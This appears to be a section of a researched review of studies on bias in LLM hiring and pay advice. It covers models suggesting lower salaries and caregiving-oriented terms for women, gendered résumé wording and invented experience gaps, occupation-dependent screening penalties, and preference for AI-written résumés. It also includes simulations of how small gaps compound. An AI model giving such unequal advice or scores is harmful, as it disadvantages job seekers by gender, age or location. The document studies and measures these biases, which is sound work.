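News coverage of this research reported a much larger gap. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that, in response to otherwise identical prompts, OpenAI's o3 model had told a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man to ask for $400,000, so the woman was advised to ask for 30% less. Women's Agenda's *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice* repeated the two figures as a finding of the study and said they were for a medical specialist in Denver.

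The figures come from screenshots credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's authors, not from the paper's results, and the paper did not test o3. Two answers also can't separate the effect of gender from the ordinary variation between answers. Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* describes running the prompt again with o3 and getting a higher figure for the woman. That was also a single trial, so it doesn't establish a gap in the other direction. The example shows that a user could get very different advice on one occasion, but it doesn't show the size of the average gap.

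### Advice to employers and platforms

When Gerszberg and colleagues asked about pay, they told the model that it was a hiring manager making an offer. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar when pooled across industries. The largest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs with the Mistral model, even though the prompt told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. But this was the worst of hundreds of combinations of model, industry and prompt, some of which would show large gaps by chance.

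*When AI Sets Wages*, a working paper by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025), found no gender gap in the hourly rates that eight AI models suggested for freelancers. The study, also described in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, used 60,000 profiles from an online marketplace, covering six kinds of work, such as bookkeeping and graphic design. The models' average suggested rates ranged from $30.72 to $45.77 an hour, which was 30% to 94% higher than the $23.60 that people had set.

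To test for gender bias, the researchers removed names and other signs of gender from each profile and added a sentence with a common male or female name from the freelancer's country. None of the models showed a significant gap in any kind of work or at any level of experience. The result surprised Cohen, according to McGill University's *When AI is used to set wages, it sets them higher* (2025). GPT-4o still showed no gap when the researchers told it to take the freelancer's gender into account. A gap appeared only when they told it that one gender charged much more and that it must price accordingly. It then suggested 19.8% more for men or 22.2% more for women, depending on which gender the prompt favoured.

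Location and age had large effects even with a neutral prompt. For profiles of US freelancers, GPT-4o suggested $71.12 an hour on average. When the researchers changed only the location to the Philippines, this fell 54% to $32.81. To test age, they added a sentence such as "Hi! I am 60 years old" to each profile. The model suggested $36.80 for a 60-year-old, 46% more than the $25.21 it suggested for a 22-year-old.

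Instructions to ignore a freelancer's location or age reduced the effect of location much more than that of age. Changing a freelancer's location from the Philippines to the United States raised the suggested rate by 107% under the neutral prompt, and by 25% under a forceful instruction not to use location. The same kind of instruction for age reduced the age difference only from 46% to 43%.

The table gives the gender gaps as percentages so that they can be compared. The percentages for Born and colleagues are based on an assumed suggested salary of $150,000 to $200,000, which is plausible for experienced managers and consultants in the United States.

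| Study | Who asks | Women's shortfall | Share of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Worker | About $1,000 | About 1% |
| Born and colleagues, stated gender | Worker | $2,408 | 1.2–1.6% |
| Born and colleagues, names, pooled | Worker | $5,820 | 2.9–3.9% |
| Born and colleagues, names, Llama 3.3 70B | Worker | $1,594 | 0.8–1.1% |
| Born and colleagues, names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worker | $15,915 | 8.0–10.6% |
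| Gerszberg and colleagues, pooled | Employer | Under 3 cents per dollar | Under 3% |
| Gerszberg and colleagues, largest gap | Employer | 11 cents per dollar | 11% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Neutral pricing expert | No significant gap | – |

Most of the averages are between 1% and 4%. For the payroll manager who might ask for $90,000, that is $900 to $3,600 a year. One recent model and one hand-picked worst case are exceptions, both around 10%.

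It isn't clear why the freelancer study found no gap when the others did. The freelancers' profiles described their services and skills in detail, while Geiger and colleagues and Sorokovikova and colleagues gave the model only a line or two about the candidate. A model with less information may rely more on stereotypes. But Gerszberg and colleagues supplied full résumés and still found a gap, so this can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different models, jobs and wording, and no one has varied these one at a time.

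### What else to ask for

Born and colleagues found that models also gave men and women different advice about terms other than salary. In their first experiment, they collected every employment term that the models suggested negotiating. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both. But women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, while men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options and other equity. These are shares of mentions, so we can't tell from them how many women received any advice about childcare.

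The second experiment addressed this by having each model rank the same 25 terms from most to least important. The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means gender made no difference and a ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 0.61 |
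| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 0.75 |

The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The prompts did not mention children, family or what the candidate wanted.

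To check whether these differences followed a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a traditional caregiver). They then compared these ratings with how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), so the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to prioritise it for men relative to women. A correlation of this strength across only 25 terms allows for exceptions, but it is hard to explain as random variation, and the pattern appeared in all four models.

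Ranking is an imperfect test because a model that moves parental leave up the list has to move something else down, even if it would rate both as important. Rozado's audit of hiring decisions had a similar problem, since models that scored men and women alike still favored women when they had to choose. But the open-ended advice in the first experiment didn't force such a choice, and it showed much the same split.

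The ranking could matter as much as the salary figure. Candidates can press for only a few things, and those who focus on remote work may not raise equity. Such differences are also harder to detect, because a candidate can't see what the model would have told someone else, whereas an employer can compare the terms it gives men and women. Born and colleagues suggest that the advice could contribute to unequal careers, but write that establishing such effects "requires behavioral and longitudinal evidence". Their audit doesn't provide that evidence, since it didn't observe what people do with the advice or follow them over time.

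### Could the different advice be accurate?

One defence of these models is that they describe the labour market correctly. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a figure showing that US women working full time are paid 84 cents for every dollar paid to men. If employers are going to offer a woman less, a lower suggested salary is a better forecast of what she will get. Born and colleagues consider a similar argument about employment terms. Women may, on average, value flexibility more and men pay more, in which case the rankings would suit many of the people who receive them.

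The size of the gaps is a rough check on the first argument. The 84-cent figure compares men and women in different jobs, so it is the wrong benchmark for two candidates with the same job and experience. A better benchmark comes from a study of 738,000 US job offers, in which women's first offers averaged 5.5% less than men's after controls. The comparison is loose because the models suggested opening requests, not offers, but Llama's gap of about 1% looks too small to reflect the market and Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 8% to 11% looks too large. The models gave different gaps for the same questions about the same labour market, so they can't all be describing it accurately.

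Even a perfect forecast would not settle what to advise, because someone who expects a low offer could lower her request to match it or raise it to compensate. In the Birchtree trial, the writer also changed the prompt to let o3 explain its answer. It advised a woman to open 5% to 10% above the 75th percentile of local pay, and gave the pay gap among doctors as a reason. A lower request could still be sensible if employers penalise women who ask for more, which a later section discusses. Geiger and colleagues and Sorokovikova and colleagues told their models to reply with only a number, so their audits can't show whether the advice accounted for that risk.

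Born and colleagues object to the advice even if it is accurate on average. Applying the average for a person's gender when the model knows only their name is what economists call statistical discrimination. The woman asking may have no children and no wish to work from home. They also argue that people's preferences partly reflect the workplaces available to them, and cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

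This objection seems right for employment terms, because a chatbot can ask users whether flexible hours matter to them instead of guessing from their names. The accuracy defence is even weaker when an employer asks for the advice, because equal-pay laws generally don't allow a company to pay a woman less than a man for the same work just because other companies do.

Location and age are harder to judge. The Philippine freelancers in Cohen and colleagues' data charged $12.41 an hour on average and the American ones $58.76, so a Filipino designer who asked for the American rate might find no clients. The researchers had also deleted every sign of experience from the profiles, so age was the best indication of it that the model had. Age might not have mattered if a profile had listed 20 years of work.

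Cohen and colleagues take no position on whether pay advice should ignore these attributes. They would otherwise expect pay for remote work to converge between countries, but they warn that it would not if freelancers used AI to set their rates. That outcome depends on freelancers following the advice and clients accepting the price, and they did not test either in the audit.

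## When AI writes the application and AI judges it

The audits described so far each test one answer, such as a score, a choice between candidates or a suggested salary. But a job seeker may now use an LLM to write her résumé, which the employer's LLM then scores, and perhaps another LLM suggests her pay. If the first model describes her less favourably than it would describe a man, an audit that starts with finished résumés will miss the difference.

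The most thorough test of this sequence is *Automating inequality?* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in November. Elass and three colleagues at Bocconi University had registered the plan in May 2024 under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). Registering a plan before collecting data makes it harder to report only favorable results. That protection is partial here because the public entry doesn't mention pay. Its two main outcomes are gender differences in the CVs that models write and in the rates at which models select them. The plan also can't have specified the six models in the published study, since none of them existed when it was registered.

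### Separating the writing from the judging

The researchers used six models (Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, or 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They then asked models to rate the candidates and suggest a salary, according to Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*.

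A woman could score lower in this set-up because the first model wrote her a weaker résumé, or because the second model marked her down for being a woman, whatever the résumé said. Telling these apart requires scores for the same text under both genders. Suppose that a résumé written for a man scores 80 when the judging model is told that the applicant is a man. A résumé written for a woman scores 79 under the label "man" and 78 under the label "woman". (These numbers are invented.) The total gap then splits into two parts:

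80 − 78 = (80 − 79) + (79 − 78)

The first bracket measures the effect of the writing by comparing two texts under one label, and the second measures the effect of the judging by comparing one text under two labels. The split between the two effects may change if the researcher compares the texts under the label "woman" instead, because a model could judge the same wording differently depending on whom it describes.

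According to Antipov, models scored the same document differently when the stated gender changed, and the wording models chose when writing also affected the score.

### What the models wrote

In women's résumés, the models put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely help anyone get promoted. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct gender references, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to predict whether each résumé was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if the two groups were the same size. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the 81% applies only to the experiment's own texts and doesn't estimate how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

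The result weakens the case for deleting names, a common remedy. Deleting them worked well on Hoffstedde and colleagues' real résumés, but it leaves the gendered wording in place when an LLM has written the résumé. Even a screening model that doesn't infer the applicant's gender will mark down more women than men if it gives little credit for being helpful.

Interview answers written by an LLM show a similar pattern. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (2024) covered 60 jobs, half male-dominated and half female-dominated. The answers written for men used more language associated with assertiveness and achievement, while those written for women used more language associated with warmth and relationships. The bias was strongest in male-dominated jobs.

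LLMs may also invent different facts for men and women. In *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025, *Nature*), ChatGPT wrote and evaluated résumés. It made women younger and less experienced than men, and rated older men's applications more highly. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, so ChatGPT was not reproducing a real one. Invented differences in experience could do more damage than differences in adjectives, because they would affect even a simple filter that counts years of work.

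Most real applicants would give the model their actual work history, and they would probably correct it if the model got it wrong. In the *PNAS* study, including detailed education and experience in the prompt reduced the differences in wording but did not remove the bias in judging. The writing step therefore probably has a smaller effect on someone who pastes in an old CV than on someone who asks for a résumé from scratch.

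### Opposite gaps that cancel out

Averaged over all 98 occupations, the gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. But in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In those where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher than men by about the same amount.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. He argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The choice of jobs surely explains some of the conflict, since audits of care work and construction could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But it can't explain all of it, because in Rozado's audit the preference for women depended on the format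 of the question, even with the same CVs.

The researchers also simulated a first round of selection based on the scores. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. This is somewhat larger than the one to three points An and colleagues estimated from their score gaps. The gap is more serious when fewer people pass. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women passed, the impact ratio would be 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. If 20% of men and 15.2% of women passed, it would be 0.76, below the threshold.

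Few women work in these occupations, so probably few apply, and the number who lose an interview this way could be small. The effect on the occupations might matter more, because a filter that turns away whichever sex is rare in an occupation would help to keep that sex rare there.

This was all a simulation in which models invented and judged the applicants, and the researchers set the rule for who passed. The 4.8 points are an estimate of what a similar automatic filter would do with no recruiter to overrule it, not a count of women whom employers have rejected. The prompts were all in English and about American jobs.

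### Pay, and attempts to fix the bias

The gap in recommended pay did not cancel out, so pay advice differed from screening, as it had for Gerszberg and colleagues. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The shortfall reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap between men and women is especially wide. For the payroll manager hoping for $90,000, 1.6% would be about $1,440 a year. The 1.6% gap is near the lower end of those in the salary audits, and Carrasco Farré notes that it is far below the real pay gap.

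When gender was signalled by a name instead of stated directly, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in the occupations with wide pay gaps. GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher salaries for women. Born and colleagues, who also used names, found that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini suggested higher salaries for men, so even two versions of one product may need separate tests.

Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, at least seven times the 2.7% penalty that an employer might hope to correct. Scores rose regardless of occupation, so the instruction would add to women's existing advantage in female-dominated jobs. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions like these to deal with bias. An employer that uses one would need to check the results for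 each occupation to know whether it works.

### Models that prefer a machine's writing

A screening model can also treat applicants unequally because of how they wrote their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had seven LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions of 2,245 résumés, using the same content. People had written the originals before generative AI became common. Each model then chose the stronger of two résumés, one it had written and one by a person or a different model.

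Xu and colleagues' simplest measure of bias is the rate at which a model selects its own résumés minus the rate at which it selects the alternatives. A model with no preference would score 0%, and one that chose its own version in 90 pairs out of 100 would score 80% (90% − 10%). They also used a stricter measure of whether a model is equally likely to recognise the better résumé regardless of who wrote it. After they controlled for quality, most of the models, including all the larger ones, showed a bias of between 68% and 88% against human-written résumés.

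They call this self-preference, but the comparisons between models only partly support that description. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing, by 69% against Llama 3.3 70B and by 28% against GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own résumés over those of other models. Their strong preference for their own résumés over human-written ones may therefore be a response to the polished style that LLMs share. If so, whether an applicant uses an LLM would matter more than whether it is the same one the employer uses.

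Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction gives 15% to 68%). If 20% of applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, the abstract's range would mean that about 25% to 32% of applicants who used the employer's LLM were. That difference could easily exceed the gender gap in the *PNAS* study. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

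This bias seems easier to reduce than gender bias. Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and tried combining its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the model's preference for its own writing over human writing by more than half.

### Who gets the advantage

A screening model that prefers AI-written résumés could produce a gender disparity even if it had no information about gender. Seo and Chung report in *When AI Met Gender* (King's College London) that women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own competence lower and see more risk in the technology. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) cites a Harvard working paper that puts the gap in adoption at about 25%.

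Suppose 60% of men and 45% of women use an LLM for their résumés, and 30% of users reach the shortlist but only 20% of non-users do. Then 26% of men would reach it (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%) and 24.5% of women (0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 20%). An audit that swapped the names on a fixed set of résumés would find no bias. The example assumes that the gender gap in general AI use carries over to job applications, which may not be true.

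Women may have some reason to be wary of using AI to write applications. Pringle describes a test by Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, in which 1,000 British adults judged the same résumé under the name Emily Clarke or James Clarke, knowing that AI had helped write it. Those who saw Emily's name were 22% more likely than those who saw James's to question whether the candidate could be trusted, and twice as likely to doubt the candidate's competence.

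This evidence deserves little weight. It comes from a think tank's survey, known through a news report, of members of the public who had no job to fill. As Pringle describes it, no group judged a résumé that they believed a person had written without AI. The participants might have been harsher on Emily by the same margin in that case, so the survey can't show that people penalise women specifically for using AI.

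If every applicant used an LLM, the gap between users and non-users would disappear, but the employer might still interview different people than if no one had used one. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three open models rewrite real résumés to suit real job adverts. The original résumés and adverts all predated ChatGPT. A program then ranked the résumés by their similarity to the advert, as some screening software does. Rewriting each résumé once replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. For comparison, shuffling the pool at random would replace three-quarters of them on average.

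Depending on the set-up, 37% to 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something that the original résumé did not support. Replacing or removing this material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. An employer that checked every claim would therefore catch the inventions but not restore the old ranking. These results don't show whether the old ranking was better at finding good employees, because similarity to an advert is only a rough guide to how well someone will do the job.

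## How small differences can grow: calculations and simulations

Most of the gaps in the audits are small, often a few hundredths of a standard deviation in a score or 1% to 4% of a salary. They could still matter if something enlarges them before they affect hiring or pay. Researchers have mostly used calculations and simulations to describe several processes that might do this. Those methods show what follows from their assumptions, some of which fit AI hiring poorly.

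### A cut-off near the top

Suppose a model's scores for men follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and its scores for equally good women follow the same curve shifted down by 0.05 standard deviations. This gap is about as large as the largest race or gender effect Vohra and Ravikiran found in their rankings. The arithmetic is the same if men score lower.

If scores are normally distributed, an employer must set the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average to pass 10% of men. That cut-off is 1.33 standard deviations above the women's average, so 9.15% of women pass and the impact ratio is 9.15 / 10, or 0.915. For any cut-off c standard deviations above the men's average, the share of women who pass is 1 − Φ(c + 0.05), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

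| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Women who miss out, per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.999 | 14 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.990 | 91 |
| 50% | 48.0% | 0.960 | 199 |
| 10% | 9.15% | 0.915 | 85 |
| 1% | 0.87% | 0.874 | 13 |

The ratio falls as the employer gets choosier because a bell curve thins out ever faster towards its end. But the number of women who miss out is largest when about half of applicants pass, where the ratio is still fairly close to 1. When nearly everyone passes, the gap hardly affects who gets through, as Gaebler and colleagues found with their lower pass mark. None of these ratios is below the 0.8 threshold. Reaching it would take a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations with a 10% pass rate, or 0.08 with a 1% pass rate.

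The calculation depends most on the assumption that the shift is the same for everyone. If a model marks down average women but not outstanding ones, a high cut-off removes the difference instead of enlarging it. The spread of scores matters too. If men and women have the same average but men's scores are 5% more spread out, a cut-off that passes 10% of women passes 11.1% of men, and one that passes 1% of women passes 1.34% of men. The ratios of women's pass rates to men's are 0.90 and 0.75, so the stricter cut-off would fail the four-fifths rule even though there would be no gap in average scores for an audit to detect.

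### The same bias, many times over

People go through many evaluations in a career, and a small disadvantage in each could add up. If a company has eight levels and promotes the top 25% of men at each level, the same shift of 0.05 means that it promotes 23.4% of women, about 0.94 times the rate for men. Over seven promotions, women become 0.64 times as likely as men to reach the top, so if the company hires equal numbers of men and women, 39% of the people at the top are women.

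This assumes that everyone gets a new score before each promotion. If people instead kept their first score, the seven rounds would amount to one very strict cut-off, and women would hold about 45% of the top jobs. Repeated rounds widen the gap most when each one adds a new penalty.

*Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996), the best-known simulation of this process, also modelled a company with eight levels. When gender explained 1% of the variation in performance ratings, women ended up with 35% of the top jobs. When it explained 5%, they had 29%. These biases are larger than they sound. A gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size explains 1% of the variation, and a gap of about 0.46 explains 5%. Even the smaller bias is four times the shift in the cut-off example.

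Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the simulation to find out what produced its result. The result appeared only after decades of ordinary promotion cycles, with a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings and a low, steady rate of people leaving at random. The effect was weaker when more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance. Differences in the spread of ratings often mattered more than differences in the average. The researchers concluded that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

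A follow-up to the original simulation also found limits to what bias alone can explain. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modelled companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Smaller companies tended to have more women in their upper levels, since fewer competitions separate the bottom from the top. Of the explanations the researchers compared, a ratings bonus for men had the strongest effect, and a wider spread of men's scores had a similar effect. But even the 5% bias left the share of women in the upper levels above the researchers' target of 17%.

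Robison-Cox and colleagues got much lower figures only when they combined bias with another factor. Dividing the company into line jobs, which run its main business, and staff jobs, which support it, cut the share of female chief executives to between 25% and 30% without any bias in ratings. Adding the 5% bias lowered the share to 5% in the largest company and 10% in the smallest.

A bias can recur much faster in hiring than in promotion, because one application may go through a CV screen, a recorded interview and a final ranking within weeks. If each of these three stages had a ratio of 0.915, the combined ratio would be 0.77. In *Bias in context*, Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022) studied a wide range of hiring scenarios, including some in which the employer also took steps to promote diversity, and concluded that small biases in evaluation have big consequences for who is hired. A later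 stage can also undo some of the harm. If a biased screen has held women to a slightly higher standard, the women who pass it are slightly better on average than the men who do, and a fair interviewer will select a higher proportion of the women.

The assumption of a constant gap is doubtful for AI. The race gap that Gao and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models reversed and then faded within about three years. A company that replaced its model every year might never apply the same bias long enough to reproduce the promotion result. Three stages of one hiring round, however, could easily all use the same model.

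### A lower starting salary

Suppose the payroll manager starts on $85,000 when she could have had $90,000, and that either salary would rise by 3% a year. She is $5,000 behind in the first year, $5,150 in the second and about $11,800 in the thirtieth. The total is

5,000 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $238,000.

The gap grows in dollars but stays the same as a percentage, with her earning 5.6% less in both the first year and the last. Much of the dollar growth may be inflation. If prices also rise by 3% a year, she loses $150,000 in today's money, or $5,000 a year for 30 years.

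What happens after the first offer makes a large difference to the total.

| After the first offer | Total shortfall over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 3% raises throughout | $238,000 |
| The same raise in dollars on either salary | $150,000 |
| 3% raises, and a pay review halves the gap after 10 years | $148,000 |
| 3% raises, and a pay review closes the gap after 10 years | $57,000 |
| 3% raises, and a new employer ignores her old salary after 5 years | $27,000 |

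The $238,000 estimate assumes that every later salary depends on the first one. The whole gap carries forward if a new employer asks what she earns now and adds 10%, but it ends if the employer pays a fixed rate for the job.

Bad advice at each job change could also make the percentage shortfall grow. If it lowered her pay by 1.6% in each of five negotiations, and each negotiation started from her previous salary, she would end up 7.7% behind. If each new employer set her pay without regard to her old salary, the shortfall would stay at 1.6%.

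Some evidence suggests that low starting pay lasts. Gibbons and Waldman, in *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, built a model to explain why groups of workers who join a firm at a low wage still earn below the average years later. In their model, this can happen because workers gain skills specific to the tasks they do. That explanation applies less well to two payroll managers who do identical work for different salaries, since both would learn the same things. It would apply if bad advice led someone to accept a lower-level job.

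All these totals also assume that the advice changed her starting salary. On a $90,000 salary with 3% raises, the 1.6% shortfall in the *PNAS* study would come to about $69,000 over 30 years, but only if the employer paid whatever she asked for. If her salary changed by only half of that difference, the total would be half as large.

### Many employers with one model

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another. That is less use if the other employer has the same model.

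Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which interviews 30% of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, and it receives the same information each time, the chance is 70%. Applicants get three interviews on average in both cases, but in the second case 30% of them get ten and the rest get none. An audit of a single employer would not reveal this difference.

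Now suppose the interview rate is 30% for men and 28% for women. If ten employers decide independently, 2.8% of men and 3.7% of women get no interview. If all ten share one model, 70% of men and 72% of women get none. Sharing a model widens the gap from about 0.9 to 2 percentage points, although most of the increase in rejections is common to both sexes. It also removes the protection applicants get when human employers disagree. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so an applicant who did badly at one had a better chance elsewhere.

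In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions become wrong when they shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities. They accept that a single employer's arbitrary rejection need not wrong the person rejected. Thousands of human deciders each have their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary, but if one algorithm replaces them all, the same quirk can exclude the same person repeatedly. Creel and Hellman extend the argument to different algorithms built on the same data, which makes it relevant to LLMs from competing companies.

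*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested that extension by giving multiple-choice hiring questions to models from ten providers. The models' biases were similar enough that the rate of systemic exclusion, in which every model rejects a candidate, ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The study attributes this similarity to shared training data and similar post-training. It did not test employers, who would add their own job descriptions, cut-offs and recruiters, which should make their decisions less alike. Bommasani and colleagues' records from pymetrics, covered later, are a better guide to how often real rejections coincide.

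Sharing a model can also be bad for employers, even when the model isn't biased against any group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that hire from the same pool, each using either its own reviewers or a more accurate shared algorithm. With separate reviewers, the firms make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate whom the other missed. With the shared algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same flawed list. Each firm may still do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet their combined hires can be worse than if both had kept their own reviewers.

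Researchers disagree about how serious the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on it for one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare in that market does not seem serious. But a limit on the total loss doesn't address Creel and Hellman's concern, because the total could be nearly the same whether rejections are spread across applicants or always fall on the same people.

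The conclusion that rejections coincide depends on the employers sharing a cut-off as well as a model. It also does not account for the fact that a candidate can take only one job. If ten employers want the same person, at least nine will fail to hire that person, and some will then go further down the list. This helps applicants just below the cut-off, but not those whom the model places near the bottom. Having a person read a random sample of the rejected applications would give those near the bottom another chance.

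### Learning from past choices

The processes described so far start with a difference between groups or, with shared models, spread one more widely. A system that learns from its own hires can create a difference where none existed, because it receives performance data only on the people it chose.

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) studied how people form false beliefs about groups in this way. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave LLMs a hiring game from this line of work. They told each model that it was a consultant filling jobs in an imaginary city. Each of the 40 rounds had one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picked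 one applicant and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know this.

Suppose a Tufa does well as a doctor in the first round. Choosing a Tufa again for the next similar job is reasonable, and it succeeds nine times out of ten. When it does, the model has two good results for the Tufa and none for anyone else. The model could learn that the others are just as good only by trying them, and no failure has prompted it to do so.

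The researchers sorted the 20 jobs into four types, according to how warm and how competent people think the workers are. They measured how unevenly each group was spread over these types with a stratification index, which is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group works in only one type. The index equals 2 minus the groups' average entropy over job types, in bits. Random choices gave 0.25 rather than 0 because, with only 40 hires, chance makes the spread somewhat uneven.

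| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models divided the groups more than older and smaller ones from the same developer, although they did better on BBQ, a standard test of bias that uses single questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely more on past results and so explore less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may behave differently.

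Which group got which jobs mostly varied from run to run, which suggests that the models were not simply repeating an association from their training. The researchers also had the models fill single vacancies with no history, then pooled 400 choices for each model. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and they took this as evidence of no initial bias because it was below the 0.25 for random assignment. That comparison is too generous because chance produces much less unevenness in 400 choices than in 40. Random assignment of 400 choices would give an index of only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.23, probably started with a slight bias, but one far too weak to explain an index of 1.79 without the feedback.

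Much of the effect depends on the high success rate. When the researchers cut it to 10%, so that an early choice usually failed, GPT-4o's choices were close to random. With more realistic rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its index rose back to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned in writing first.

Information about the individual also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, and most models came close to random assignment. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Real CVs contain far more useful information than the game did, so the effect in real hiring is probably smaller, though Gemini and Claude still had an index of around 0.6 in the resettlement test.

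The most effective remedy was a bonus that shrank each time the model chose the same group for the same type of job. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups across jobs more evenly than chance would. Asking the models to be fair worked less well. But when the researchers made the groups suited to different jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires, so an employer would need some idea of whether the groups really differed before using it.

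The loop also requires a system that retains information about past hires. An LLM that scores each CV in a new conversation has no record of whom the company hired, so it can't learn in this way. An AI agent that keeps notes on past hires could, and so could a model that a company retrains on its own records. The process would be slow because job performance takes months to judge. An audit on the day the company installed such a system could correctly find no bias, because the difference would appear only later.

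## Experiments on whether people follow biased hiring recommendations

The calculations in the last section were mostly for employers that act on a model's scores automatically. If a recruiter makes the decision, a biased recommendation changes the outcome only when the recruiter follows it. Many employers expect recruiters to catch the bias, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly for that purpose. Researchers have tested this by giving people biased recommendations and recording whom they chose. People reproduced nearly all of the AI's bias in one experiment, but in others they ignored much of it or partly corrected it.

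### Choosing three candidates out of five

Wilson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people copy biased recommendations. Their 528 participants, US adults from an online panel, pretended to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Half were high-status jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, that paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The other half, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

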